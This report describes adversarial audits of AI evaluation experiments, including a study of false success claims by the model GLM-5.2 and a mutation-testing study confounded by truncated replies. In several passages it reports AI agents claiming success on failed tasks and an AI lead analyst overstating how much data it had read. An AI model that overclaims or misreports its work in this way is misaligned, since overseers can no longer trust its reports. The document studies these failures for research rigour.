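# Adversarial auditing of experiments in AI interpretability and evaluation

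## What an adversarial audit of an experiment is

An adversarial audit is a review of an experiment in which the auditor is assigned to try to show that the result is wrong or has another explanation. The auditor can be a person or an AI model, but must be separate from whoever produced the result. Researchers use these audits in AI interpretability and evaluation. Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying its weights and its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs). Evaluation research measures what a model does, such as how often it answers honestly or finishes a programming task. Both rely on prompts, test software, scoring code and often a second AI model that grades the answers, and a fault in any of these can produce a result that is mistaken for a discovery about the model.

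*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that releasing code and results is now routine but doesn't show whether the experiment's design could have falsified the hypothesis. For example, an agent might change a method, a dataset and a training setting all at once, then credit the gain to its method without having tested whether the method caused it.

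### One full cycle

No standard fixes the procedure. The version below combines steps from several studies of 2026, which differ in how many of them they include.

| Step | What the auditor receives | What the auditor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers write and freeze the plan | The dated plan | Nothing yet |
| Pre-run audit | Plan, code, pilot data | Propose rival explanations, try the code on planted cases, ask for an amendment, hold up the launch |
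| Main run | Run logs | Check that the running files match the frozen ones |
| Post-run audit | Raw outputs, analysis code, draft claims | Recompute scores, test rival explanations, declare the result broken or inconclusive |
| Log | The researchers' reply to each finding | Dispute the reply; the finding stays in the log either way |
| Researchers freeze a changed plan | The new plan, with a reason for each change | Audit it like the old one |
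| Fresh data | New raw outputs | Audit them like the old ones |

The frozen plan is a preregistration, a dated record of hypotheses, measures and decision rules that the researchers fix before they see results. For *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), an interpretability study, the researchers computed a hash of their criteria file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file) and archived it before they produced any corresponding measurement. The file held thresholds, evaluation sets, random seeds and the wording of the claim that each outcome would allow. Such plans contain gates, which are criteria fixed in advance that decide whether the next stage goes ahead and in what form. Researchers need to write the branch for failure at the start because they are reluctant to write it afterwards. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), two of the verdicts came from branches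 that the researchers "would have preferred not to fire".

Finding a confound, a factor that varies together with the one under study and could explain the result instead, wastes the least work if the audit happens before the run. The auditor can also ask for a positive control, in which the researchers plant a known effect and check that the instrument detects it. Researchers also choose how much power to give the auditor. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) used a reviewer model from a different model family (models from another developer, which are less likely to share blind spots) to audit the design and the integrity of the data in separate sessions. The reviewer could make a result inconclusive, but it could not declare a gate passed. This limit is sensible because AI auditors miss flaws and raise false alarms. Under it, a mistaken auditor can make the researchers lose a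 usable result, but it cannot make an experiment count as a success.

The auditor mostly waits during the run. The software in the same study would not start unless the sealed files matched, and the researchers had tested it on separate tasks so that nothing from the trial could enter the main sample. The auditor will later need the raw record. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of when the model Claude Opus 5 adopts false claims, the researchers stored the exact bytes of every request along with the response or the error. They could then derive all scores again from the raw responses, and an independent review recomputed the registered statistics. The researchers caution in their appendix that hashes and manifests establish that the evidence is original and complete but are not evidence about behaviour, so preserving the records of a confounded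 experiment does not remove the confound.

The post-run audit also covers the prose. For *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, a program took every statement in the manuscript that a confidence interval excludes zero and compared it with the interval printed beside it.

A result counts as broken if the auditor finds an error whose correction changes the verdict under the frozen rule, or a rival explanation that the data cannot exclude. It also breaks if the instrument misses a planted effect or detects one where there is none. Sometimes only the wording is wrong, because the researchers claimed more than they measured. An auditor who names a possible confound has to show that it could produce an effect of roughly the observed size. When a result breaks, the claim may well still be true, but this experiment no longer supports it.

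Findings go into a log, and changes to the plan are recorded as dated, disclosed amendments. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) followed a strict version of this rule, under which an undisclosed deviation voids the gate. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows why such strictness is useful. Its frozen plan set a margin of 2 percentage points, then added a phrase that seemed to allow each claim its own margin. The researchers chose the second reading, which raised the number of claims below their planning threshold from 1 of 12 to 5. A further ruling lowered it to 4, which was the published headline for ten days until an amendment withdrew it and restored the uniform margin, giving 1 of 11. Each amendment in that study records whether anyone had inspected results before the decision, so readers can trace how the ambiguous phrase changed the headline.

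### An invented example: the lie detector and the length of the text

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to tell the model's lies from its true statements. The probe reaches 92% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the model represents lying internally and that the probe can detect this representation.

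The auditor notices that the lies in the dataset tend to be longer than the true statements, and trains a classifier on text length alone. The classifier reaches 88% accuracy.

This does not prove that the probe uses length. The probe is right on 92% of the statements and the length classifier on 88%, so the probe must be right on at least 4% of the statements where the length classifier is wrong, measured as a share of the whole set. Something other than this simple use of length therefore contributes to the probe's accuracy, but it could be punctuation or a subtler use of length. The main result has also shrunk from 42 points above chance to 4 points above the length classifier, a margin the experiment was not designed to study.

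The changed plan pairs each lie with a true statement of nearly the same length. The researchers first check that the length-only classifier scores no higher than 53% on 1,000 new statements, which is near the top of the range expected from guessing. If it scores higher, the matching has failed and they do not test the probe. Otherwise, they test the original probe, unchanged, on the new statements. If the probe reads only length, its accuracy will fall to about 50%. If its accuracy stays near 92%, length does not explain the result. If it scores around 70%, the plan states in advance that the researchers may report that the probe picks up a weaker signal that length does not explain. They also train a second probe on length-matched statements to test whether the activations carry any sign of lying besides length, which is possible even if the original probe fails.

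Rescuing the old data would take less work. The researchers could drop the longest statements, match lengths in bands of five or ten words, subtract the effect of length statistically, or try another layer of the network. If length is the only signal, each analysis at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. Across k independent analyses, the probability of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for k = 5, 40% for k = 10 and 64% for k = 20.

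The formula is only a guide because analyses of one dataset overlap, but trying several analyses does raise the false-positive rate. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, reports a simulation by Simmons and colleagues (2011), who varied five choices common in psychology, such as which of two outcomes to use and whether to add more observations. The false-positive rate rose from 5% to over 60%.

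With AI agents, this kind of search takes almost no effort. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals, and required both to use defensible methods. The agent told to find a link between vitamin D and depression reported that depression questionnaire scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (p = 0.0006). The agent told to find no link reported a change of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than the two verdicts alone suggest. Per 1 nmol/L, the first estimate is −0.0045, which is inside the second agent's confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The second agent reported "no evidence", but its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first agent found.

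This is why fresh data are needed. Particle physicists follow the same rule. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), early data that helped to define an analysis must be left out of the final result if the analysis is to count as fully blind. Fresh data do not help a team that repeats the cycle until something passes. Ten new samples give ten chances of a false positive, just as ten analyses do, so the log has to record how many rounds the team ran.

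### Severity, and the dispute over preregistration

The length-matched test is more severe than the original. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, compares two definitions of severity. Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's definition, a hypothesis passes a severe test when it would very probably not have passed, or not so well, if it were false. The probe's 92% doesn't meet this standard, because a probe that detected only length would still have scored around 88%, and the researchers would have written much the same paper. On length-matched statements such a probe would score about 50%, so a high score there is unlikely if the probe detects only length.

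Karl Popper's measure divides the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If the evidence is "the probe scores above 80%", the hypothesis might make it 95% likely (these numbers are again invented). On the original data, where length alone gives 88%, such a score is perhaps 90% likely even without the hypothesis, so the ratio is 1.06. On matched data it might be 20% likely without the hypothesis, which makes the ratio 4.75. Popper also wanted the evidence to have a probability well under one half given background knowledge, and the test to set the hypothesis against a serious rival with a conflicting prediction.

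Daniël Lakens, a psychologist, holds that the purpose of preregistration is to let others judge a test's severity, meaning how capable it was of falsifying the prediction. Rubin grants that this may work under Mayo's definition of severity, since hidden choices raise the error rate and a dated plan exposes them. He denies that it works under Popper's definition, where severity depends on the logical relation between hypothesis, evidence and background knowledge, not on the researcher's motives for choosing them. On that view, other scientists' criticism deals with bias. Rubin also argues that even under Mayo's definition, the benefit disappears once a plan permits deviations. If researchers may adjust the procedure in response to the sample, a long run of repetitions would include an unknown number of adjustments, so nobody can state the false-positive rate. According to Maziarz, Lakens holds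 that some deviations make the conclusion more valid, for example when an assumption of the planned analysis turns out to be false.

Much of Rubin's criticism does not apply to the audit cycle. His second argument is about changes that depend on the sample under test, but an amendment frozen before new data exist depends only on the old sample. On Popper's account, the auditor also contributes a serious rival hypothesis, which preregistration cannot guarantee. In the invented example, that rival was text length, and the original plan could have been flawless without mentioning it.

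Maziarz raises a different problem, which the cycle handles less well. He argues that even an ideal preregistration leaves researchers free to choose, in advance, a design likely to give a novel result. He calls this "pre-hacking" and expects it to produce a literature of careful, preregistered studies that contradict each other. An auditor who sees only one team's plan is unlikely to notice pre-hacking.

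### Origins and neighbouring practices

The oldest precursor of the adversarial audit is blind analysis in physics, which *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines as a measurement "performed without looking at the answer". An early case was Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He did not accurately measure one angle in the apparatus until he had finished the analysis, so he could not steer the result towards an expected value. Blinding guards against the habit, described in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, of looking for bugs while a result disagrees with accepted theory and stopping when it agrees. In particle physics, the method goes back to Luis Alvarez, who suggested it to a group that had claimed to find free quarks. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group published no further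 results on free quarks.

Physicists also provided a model for the positive control. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the analysis teams identified a strong gravitational-wave candidate and learned only after completing their work that it was a "blind injection", a planted signal. They had known that injections might happen, but not when.

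The dissenting paper *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that blinding can severely hinder the search for systematic errors and rule out the study of unexpected events. A post-run auditor, who sees everything but did not produce the result, can do some of the work that blinding prevents the researcher from doing.

For a registered report, a journal reviews the introduction and methods before data collection and commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 standard psychology articles but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a smaller gap in sport science. First hypotheses were supported in 86% of standard articles and 70% of registered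 reports, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. Across all hypotheses, the rates were 79% and 54%, a significant difference. For an early case from parapsychology, where most scientists expect no true effects, *Registered reports* gives 28.4% significant tests in ordinary papers and 8.4% in registered ones, and the confidence interval for the registered papers includes the 5% expected by chance.

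Not all of this can be credited to the dated plan. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but no lower share of positive results and no smaller effects. The results seen in registered reports may therefore come from the review before data collection and the promise to publish, or from authors choosing that format for hypotheses they already doubt. For audits, the comparison suggests that a plan helps rather little unless a critic reviews it.

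In an adversarial collaboration, scientists with rival theories design a study together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, and 27 said they would do it again. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and for 41% the answer was complicated. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent. All the projects had been published or were close to publication, which probably makes the method look better than it is. An auditor, unlike such a collaborator, has no theory to defend, tries only to refute the result, and need not agree to the final text.

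Peer reviewers usually read a finished manuscript and judge whether it deserves publication. Fa and Culjak call this a plausibility filter and want reviewers to try to refute the main claim instead, using AI agents and a runnable copy of the analysis. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning conferences have no robust process for correcting errors in published papers and should create a track for refutations.

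Replication asks whether the same procedure gives the same result again. A faithful replication of the invented lie detector would return 92%, confound included.

An adversarial audit, as this report uses the term, examines an experiment. In AI safety, "audit" can also mean investigating a model to find out whether training gave it a hidden goal, as in the work of Marks and colleagues (2025). An adversarial audit can examine that kind of audit too.

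### The case for standing audits in interpretability

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose making auditing a permanent institution for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside neural networks. They open with two peer-reviewed papers that reached conflicting conclusions about small networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects, into a third. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network turns the elements into matrices and multiplies them, while Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that it works with cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group.

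Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled the two papers. Both had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons jointly compute the answer, and both had overlooked that the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors. Lan and colleagues say that methodological inconsistencies made the two papers incomparable. In Wu and colleagues' slightly different account, all three teams studied the same task and architecture, and the problem was that the explanations were incomplete and nobody had tested them hard enough.

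Stander and colleagues supported the coset explanation by altering the network's internals and watching the effect, but these tests were not severe enough, because a false explanation would also have passed them. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and the results pointed in the same direction.

They instead turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network faster than trying every input. Across 100 networks, the program based on the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the rest, and they claim to understand only the half with high guarantees. They add that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the translation into a program may have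 been too pessimistic.

Lan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical audit. A hospital model flags patient descriptions as urgent, and a study claims to have found the components responsible by activation patching. This method takes a component's activations from a run on the original text, inserts them into a run on a text with the symptoms altered, and checks whether the "urgent" verdict returns. The auditors inspect the data, the altered texts and the baselines, and find them sound. They also reproduce the main plots on fresh examples. They then notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they recompute the results with the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components show no effect or a negative one. The central claim fails even though the replication succeeded,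 and the researchers have to start again with metrics fixed in advance.

To make such checks routine, Lan and colleagues want a public platform for critiques, replications and negative results, guidelines based on those discussions, and tools that trace each claim back to its evidence. They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by asking for minimal, revisable ones and arguing that methods such as activation patching will outlast the current tools. They concede that the platform has no users yet and warn against the false sense of rigour that comes from passing a checklist. Their opening case supports this warning. A third team kept investigating group networks after two explanations had passed review, and settled the dispute with a kind of test that neither earlier paper had used. The case is therefore stronger evidence for continued scrutiny than for written guidelines.

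## An honesty evaluation audited before launch and after the results

Justin Bronder had auditors examine the work for *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, published in July 2026, both before the largest experiment ran and after its results were in. To study how much of a model's apparent honesty comes from the test, Bronder kept one model fixed and varied the test, including the verdicts the model could give, the information it had about winning and how the text described its remaining budget.

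### A game whose engine holds the truth

The test is a text adventure, a game played by writing sentences. An ordinary program, the game engine, holds a map of connected sites. On a solvable map, one site is the target and has a secret token, and the player wins by committing to that site with its token. The player is GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, is both interpreter and narrator. As interpreter, it turns each of the player's messages into one of six operations, such as taking a measurement or halting. As narrator, it turns the engine's response into a description. Haiku never learns the target or the token, so its wording cannot give them away.

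The game ends when the player wins, uses up its budget or halts. A player that halts must give a verdict and a confidence. "Complete" means the player has finished its quest, and "unreachable" means the quest cannot be finished. Bronder calls both verdicts strong claims. Later experiments added "incomplete", for a player that cannot yet tell.

A correct commitment immediately wins and ends the game, so a player that halts and declares the quest complete is always wrong. The study can therefore count unsupported claims of success, but it cannot measure how well the player recognises real success.

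It matters that a program does the scoring, rather than the agent or an AI judge. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of customer-service agents and found that the agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks. AI judges were poor at telling these runs from real successes. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

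### Three plans of unequal strength

| Experiment | Games | What varied | When Bronder fixed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 40 (4 maps, 10 games each) | Nothing | During the run, before anyone read a game |
| Three verdicts | 160, plus 60 in a disclosure arm | Difficulty, and whether the player knew how to win | 18 seconds before the main run |
| Voices | 300 (12 maps, 5 games on each in 5 conditions) | The narrator's voice and the display of the budget | Before launch, after a pilot and an audit |

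The plan for the repeats is the weakest, because the only evidence that nobody had looked at the games is the project's own statement. For the three-verdict experiment, the log of the main run records the exact version of the committed rules and shows no local changes. The log of the disclosure arm shows uncommitted changes, which Bronder thinks were most likely an unfinished analysis script that the project froze late. For the voice experiment, the analysis script was in place before the first condition finished.

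Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, expects researchers to make their plan public before they collect data. None of the three plans meets that standard, since the repository became public only when Bronder submitted the paper. The logs are good evidence that the published runs followed the committed rules, but they cannot rule out earlier unpublished runs. In the template, Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and the number of prompts they tried. The voice plan partly meets this request because it includes an awkward finding from its pilot, recorded before launch. For the next series of experiments, Bronder plans to use an outside registry and cryptographic timestamps.

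### Unstable verdicts, and repeated runs as the unit of analysis

In the first experiment, the player played each of four maps ten times under identical settings. Under the plan, a map was stable if the same outcome occurred in at least eight of its ten games. Only one map passed, with nine "complete" verdicts and one "unreachable". On another map, the player declared the quest complete five times and unreachable four times, and ran out of budget once. An evaluator who ran that map once could have reported either a false claim of success or a false claim of impossibility.

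The plan had already specified how to respond to this result. The next experiment used the distribution of verdicts on each map, over at least ten games, as its unit of analysis. The project also relabelled its earlier comparisons of single runs as single draws.

Ten games give only a rough label. If a player's true chance of giving its usual verdict is 80%, it has a 68% chance of giving that verdict at least eight times in ten, so about a third of such maps would fall short of eight. Bronder acknowledged this limit in the plan. Some labels later changed in both directions, but by then the available verdicts had changed too.

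Larger studies support the general point. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents scientific tasks and ran every configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others did not. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 runs on a standard programming benchmark, where single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

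For the voice experiment, Bronder reduced the repeats to five per map and compared conditions on each of twelve maps. Wiedmann and colleagues found that roughly five repeats were necessary to compare configurations, though on very different tasks.

### From two verdicts to three

The first experiment had only two labels, "complete" and "unreachable". If a player halted without declaring success, the interpreter was told to "use unreachable". A player that stopped because it could not tell would be recorded as claiming that the quest was impossible. Bronder added the label "incomplete" and reran the same four maps ten times each.

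| Outcome | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Unreachable | 16 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Incomplete | not available | 28 of 40 |
| Out of budget | 2 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Strong claims fell from 38 of 40 to 7 of 40, but the new verdict was not the only change. The interpreter also received an example of each verdict and a rule to choose the weaker claim when a message was ambiguous. Some of the 16 "unreachable" verdicts probably came from the old catch-all instruction rather than from anything the player believed, which would explain why all of them disappeared.

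The two runs also took place at different times, and the model, which its developer hosts, may have changed in between. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent byte-identical requests to hosted models a day apart and found agreement of 0.78, where their plan required 0.99. Replays on the same day were no better. Their models ranked ten items, and such a ranking is more easily disturbed than a choice among three verdicts, so this kind of noise is unlikely to explain a drop of 31 games in 40. Still, the comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between the runs.

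A missing option can have this effect on other models. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked models about public reaction to a post whose replies they could not see. In free text, GPT-5.5 answered that it had no information in 98% of trials. When a form required a value for sentiment, it invented one in all 40 trials, but it never did so when the form also allowed "insufficient evidence". All nine open-weight models still invented answers in at least 60% of trials with that option, so an evaluator who adds a verdict has to check that the model will use it.

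GLM-5.2 chose "incomplete" in 93 of the 158 valid games across the whole three-verdict experiment. This could be good judgement. But the engine can never score "incomplete" as false, so the player may have picked it as the safe option without learning anything about its own uncertainty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the second explanation. In twelve versions of small open models, a line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the confidence that the models needed before answering from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

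The remaining strong claims show no sign of good judgement either. Each solvable map had an unsolvable twin with the same layout and budget but no target. Of the 33 false "complete" verdicts, 16 came from solvable maps and 17 from unsolvable ones. On maps with a nearby target, false verdicts rose from 1 in 10 games to 4 in 10 and then 6 in 10 as the player's spare budget grew, and the pattern was similar on the unsolvable twins. With a more distant target, the rate stayed low whatever the budget. Bronder plans to score "incomplete" verdicts against the evidence a player has gathered, which would separate justified refusals from habitual ones.

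### One sentence about how to win

The player in these games did not know exactly what completed the quest. In the disclosure arm, Bronder added one sentence to the opening text of six solvable maps, explaining that only a commitment to the target with its token completes the quest and that "a halt declaring completion does not itself complete anything".

False verdicts fell from 18 of 59 valid games to 0 of 58. Much of this drop came from players halting less often: 43 of the 59 uninformed players halted, against 10 of the 58 informed ones. Among games that reached a halt, false verdicts fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10. If informed players had kept the old rate of 42% false verdicts per halt, the probability of seeing none in ten halts would be 0.58^10, or about 0.4%. This calculation treats the games as independent, although many of them share a map. Zero false verdicts in ten halts is also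 compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, so the result does not establish that disclosure eliminates false verdicts.

The informed players attempted a winning commitment in 42 of 58 games, compared with 4 of 59 before. Some worked systematically through combinations of site and token, but none of the informed players won.

A player that declared its quest complete without being told the completion criterion may have misunderstood what completion required. An evaluator who saw only those games might have called the model dishonest. Bronder recommends that evaluators also run a version that discloses the criterion and, if false verdicts become much rarer, conclude that the original test was measuring the effect of hiding the rule.

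### The audit before launch

The third experiment tested the narrator's voice. In three conditions, the narrator wrote in the style of a heroic saga, an incident report or a work log. In the fourth, the control, it had no assigned voice. All four showed the budget as a lantern that dims as the player spends. A fifth condition also had no assigned voice but showed the budget as a plain number.

The lead analyst was a session of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. After a small pilot, it concluded that the control was clean, with no drift in how the narrator described the budget. Bronder then had this conclusion audited by a separate Fable 5 session that shared no working context with the first.

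The auditor scanned every turn. The lead had read only the first 4 of roughly 12 narrations in each condition, but had reported its conclusion as confidently as if it had read them all. The drift appeared in the middle of the game, as the budget ran down. The narrator then described the lantern as closer to going out than it was, even without a voice.

If the experiment had gone ahead on the lead's reading, false scarcity in the saga condition would have looked like an effect of the saga voice. Instead, the project repaired the detector that flags contradictions between the narration and the engine, and froze it again before any main game existed. The control became a baseline for the drift that all four lantern conditions share, and the project disclosed that drift in the plan. The plan no longer relied on the narrator to describe the budget accurately. It guaranteed only that every budget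 event gave the remaining and starting amounts, which held in all 48 pilot checks.

### A falsified prediction

The plan's predicted order, from most to fewest strong claims, was the heroic voice, the control, then the incident report and the work log, with ties allowed among the last three.

| Voice | Budget display | Strong claims | Incomplete | Out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroic saga | Lantern | 19 of 60 | 27 | 14 |
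| Incident report | Lantern | 17 of 60 | 32 | 11 |
| Work log | Lantern | 19 of 60 | 35 | 6 |
| None (control) | Lantern | 9 of 60 | 43 | 8 |
| None | Meter | 23 of 60 | 32 | 5 |

The prediction failed. The three voices gave almost the same result, and the control came last instead of second. The plan had stated beforehand that a null result on the voices was publishable and "must not be tortured".

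Strong claims were also about twice as common with a voice as without one (55 of 180 games against 9 of 60), and more common with the meter than with the lantern. Bronder labels both patterns exploratory. Both depend on the control's count of 9 in 60, so an unusually low count there would produce both. The map-by-map comparison makes chance alone a less likely explanation, because the voices together exceeded the control on 10 of 12 maps and never fell below it, and the meter exceeded it on 8 maps and fell below it on 1.

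### The audit after the results

For the second audit, another Fable 5 session wrote its own parser (a program that extracts data from the logs) and reproduced every headline number. It also found faults in the project's frozen parser, which paired the numbers in the narration with the engine's values. The frozen parser assumed a fixed starting budget, although budgets ranged from 18 to 96, and it took the leftmost match in a passage, which could be the wrong number. It also missed one figure that the narrator made up.

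Freezing a parser prevents analysts from tuning it to make the results look right, but it also preserves any bugs. The project recorded the bugs as an erratum and counted narration errors using a separate extraction.

Checks on the written claims also found two figures from earlier prose that could not be reproduced, so the paper uses recomputed ones. During the reconciliation, a session was too quick to declare other figures unreproducible, including the disclosure result, a drop from 18 of 59 to 0 of 58. After restricting the count to the maps used in both arms, as the original notes specified, the analysts reproduced the exact figures. Auditors can discard a sound result if they reject a number before finding out how it was counted.

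### Why a second model family checked the numbers

The lead analyst and both auditors were sessions of one Claude model. Bronder warns that they share assumptions and might all overlook cases where the narrator understated the budget. The narrator whose prose they checked was also one of Anthropic's Claude models.

GLM-5.2 therefore extracted every mention of the budget from all 5,181 narrations that contained one. The 3,636 values it found agreed with the project's pairing of narrations and game events in 99.59% of cases, leaving about 15 disagreements. This check did not depend on the faulty parser.

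The same extraction showed how widely the drift from the pilot had spread. Under counting rules fixed beforehand, 407 descriptions contradicted the engine, and 95% of those understated the budget. The narrator tended to describe a nearly full lantern as down to a half, a third or a quarter. The control contained 117 of the contradictions, more than the incident report or the work log, so the first auditor had been right to reject the claim that the control was clean. The meter condition contained 2. A registered test found no support for the hypothesis that this distortion explained the players' verdicts. At the last mention of the budget in a game, the median error was zero in every condition.

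GLM-5.2 was a less independent choice for a second task, because it had been the player and was now coding its own model's writing. It re-coded the player's closing messages in all 87 games that ended in a strong claim, looking for speeches that replaced the missing win with some larger meaning, such as "the quest was the walking". A model from OpenAI read the same messages, which largely makes up for this weakness. In the 19 work-log games, the human judge confirmed no such language, GLM-5.2 found none, and the OpenAI model found one case.

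Comparison with a second human coder exposed a flaw in how the project had sampled these messages. The first-stage coder had already flagged all 28 cases. The judge answered yes to 21 of them and the second coder to 26, and two people answering at random at those rates would agree 71% of the time. The judge and the second coder agreed on 19 cases, or 68%, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was −0.13. The next series will include cases that nobody flagged.

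Using a second model family is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that adding a reviewer from another family caught more planted errors than repeating a same-model review, though the other model may have been the better reviewer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that pairing models from different families barely changes how often both accept the same false claim.

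### A planned placebo instruction

The most useful contribution to Bronder's study from another model family was a criticism of the design by a GPT-5.6 reviewer from OpenAI. Each voice required an extra block of instructions in the narrator's prompt, which the control did not have, so the doubling of strong claims could come from the voice or from the extra block.

The next series will include a placebo, an instruction block with the same structure but no content about voice. If the rate of strong claims stays near the control's 15%, the voice is the better explanation. If it rises to about 30%, the extra block is enough to produce the effect. The confound was already visible in the prompts before launch, when adding a sixth condition would have required 60 more games.

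### Halts that the player never made

In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the interpreter recorded a halt with the verdict "complete" and a confidence of 0.75. The project then traced the source of all 256 halts in the voice experiment. The player had clearly decided to stop in 245, the interpreter had made the decision in 8, and 3 were ambiguous.

The eleven doubtful halts are a small share of the 256, but ten of them carried the verdict "complete". Five were in the heroic condition, four in the meter condition and none in the control. Without them, the number of strong claims in the heroic condition falls from 19 to 14, which moves it from joint first among the voices to last. The voices together still have a higher rate of strong claims than the control, at 27% compared with 15%.

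The interpreter could assign only one operation to each message, and it sometimes chose a halt when a player combined a move with an assessment of its progress. It could also mark a message as unmappable, which it did 83 times elsewhere in these games but never at a halt. In 7 of the 11 cases, it also attached to the verdict a confidence that the player had expressed about something else, such as the accuracy of its map. For the next series, Bronder has specified a guard that lets only the player decide to stop and requires any confidence to refer to the verdict itself.

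A follow-up audit of 30 randomly chosen halts led to a second change. In all 17 cases where the player had clearly halted and stated a number, the number referred to the verdict. But the interpreter had converted verbal confidence inconsistently, turning "high" into 0.85 in one game and 0.9 in another. The next interpreter will use a fixed table to convert words into numbers.

### One player and one narrator

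All these results come from GLM-5.2 playing in one invented world, with Haiku 4.5 as narrator and interpreter. The maps come from one generator and resemble each other, and repeated games on a map are not independent, so ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. Bronder does not expect the effect sizes to carry over to other systems and draws no conclusion about the character of GLM-5.2. The next series is meant to try a different narrator and repeat the player's part with an open-weight model on local hardware, where the exact version can be fixed.

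The evidence about the audits is limited, partly because the account of what the auditors found comes from the project they were auditing. The Fable 5 lead analyst produced the analyses, the code and much of the paper's text, while Bronder approved the plans and launches and ruled on the coded messages. Nobody planted known errors to measure how many the auditors would miss, and the audit before launch missed both the prompt confound and the interpreter's misreading of halts.

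## A strong cross-model result that came from truncated replies

In July 2026, Jeff Otterson reported two experiments on software tests written by language models. The first seemed to show that criticism from a second developer's model makes the tests far better, with p = 9.5 × 10^-66. The effect disappeared after Otterson fixed the software that ran the experiment, which had been cutting off the wordier model's replies. An adversarial review found this fault after the data had been collected. A later review of the manuscript found a separate confound, and Otterson designed the second experiment to remove it.

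### Planted defects, a Tester and a Critic

Language models now often write both a program and the tests meant to check it. Coverage, a common measure of tests, records which lines ran, but a test can run a line without checking that the line does the right thing. Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests detect defects. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small defect, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the mutant survives if they all pass.

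Otterson gave language models two roles. The Tester writes an initial set of tests, called a suite. The mutation tool lists the mutants that survive this suite, and the Critic writes new tests aimed at them. The loop runs for at most four rounds and stops early if no mutants survive or if two rounds in a row kill no new mutants. No model judges another model's work. A new test counts only if it passes twice on the unaltered program, and the software rejects a whole test file if it is malformed.

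The experiment had three arms:

- **One-shot:** the Tester works alone.
- **Same-family loop:** the Critic comes from the same developer as the Tester.
- **Cross-family loop:** the Critic comes from a different developer.

Otterson preregistered two hypotheses, that the same-family loop kills more mutants than one-shot testing and that the cross-family loop kills more than the same-family loop. Each would count as supported only if a pooled test gave p < 0.05 in the predicted direction, and Otterson promised to report a null result as prominently as a positive one. The software started an arm only if the protocol file matched the committed version byte for byte.

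Each arm ran once on each of five Python modules. Three came from Otterson's own projects, and the other two came from the widely used libraries packaging and idna. To choose these libraries, Otterson went down a list of the most downloaded packages and took the first two that met fixed criteria.

### How the limit produced the effect

The software limited every reply from the first developer's model to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but set no limit for the second developer's model. This difference mattered because the same-family Critic wrote very long replies.

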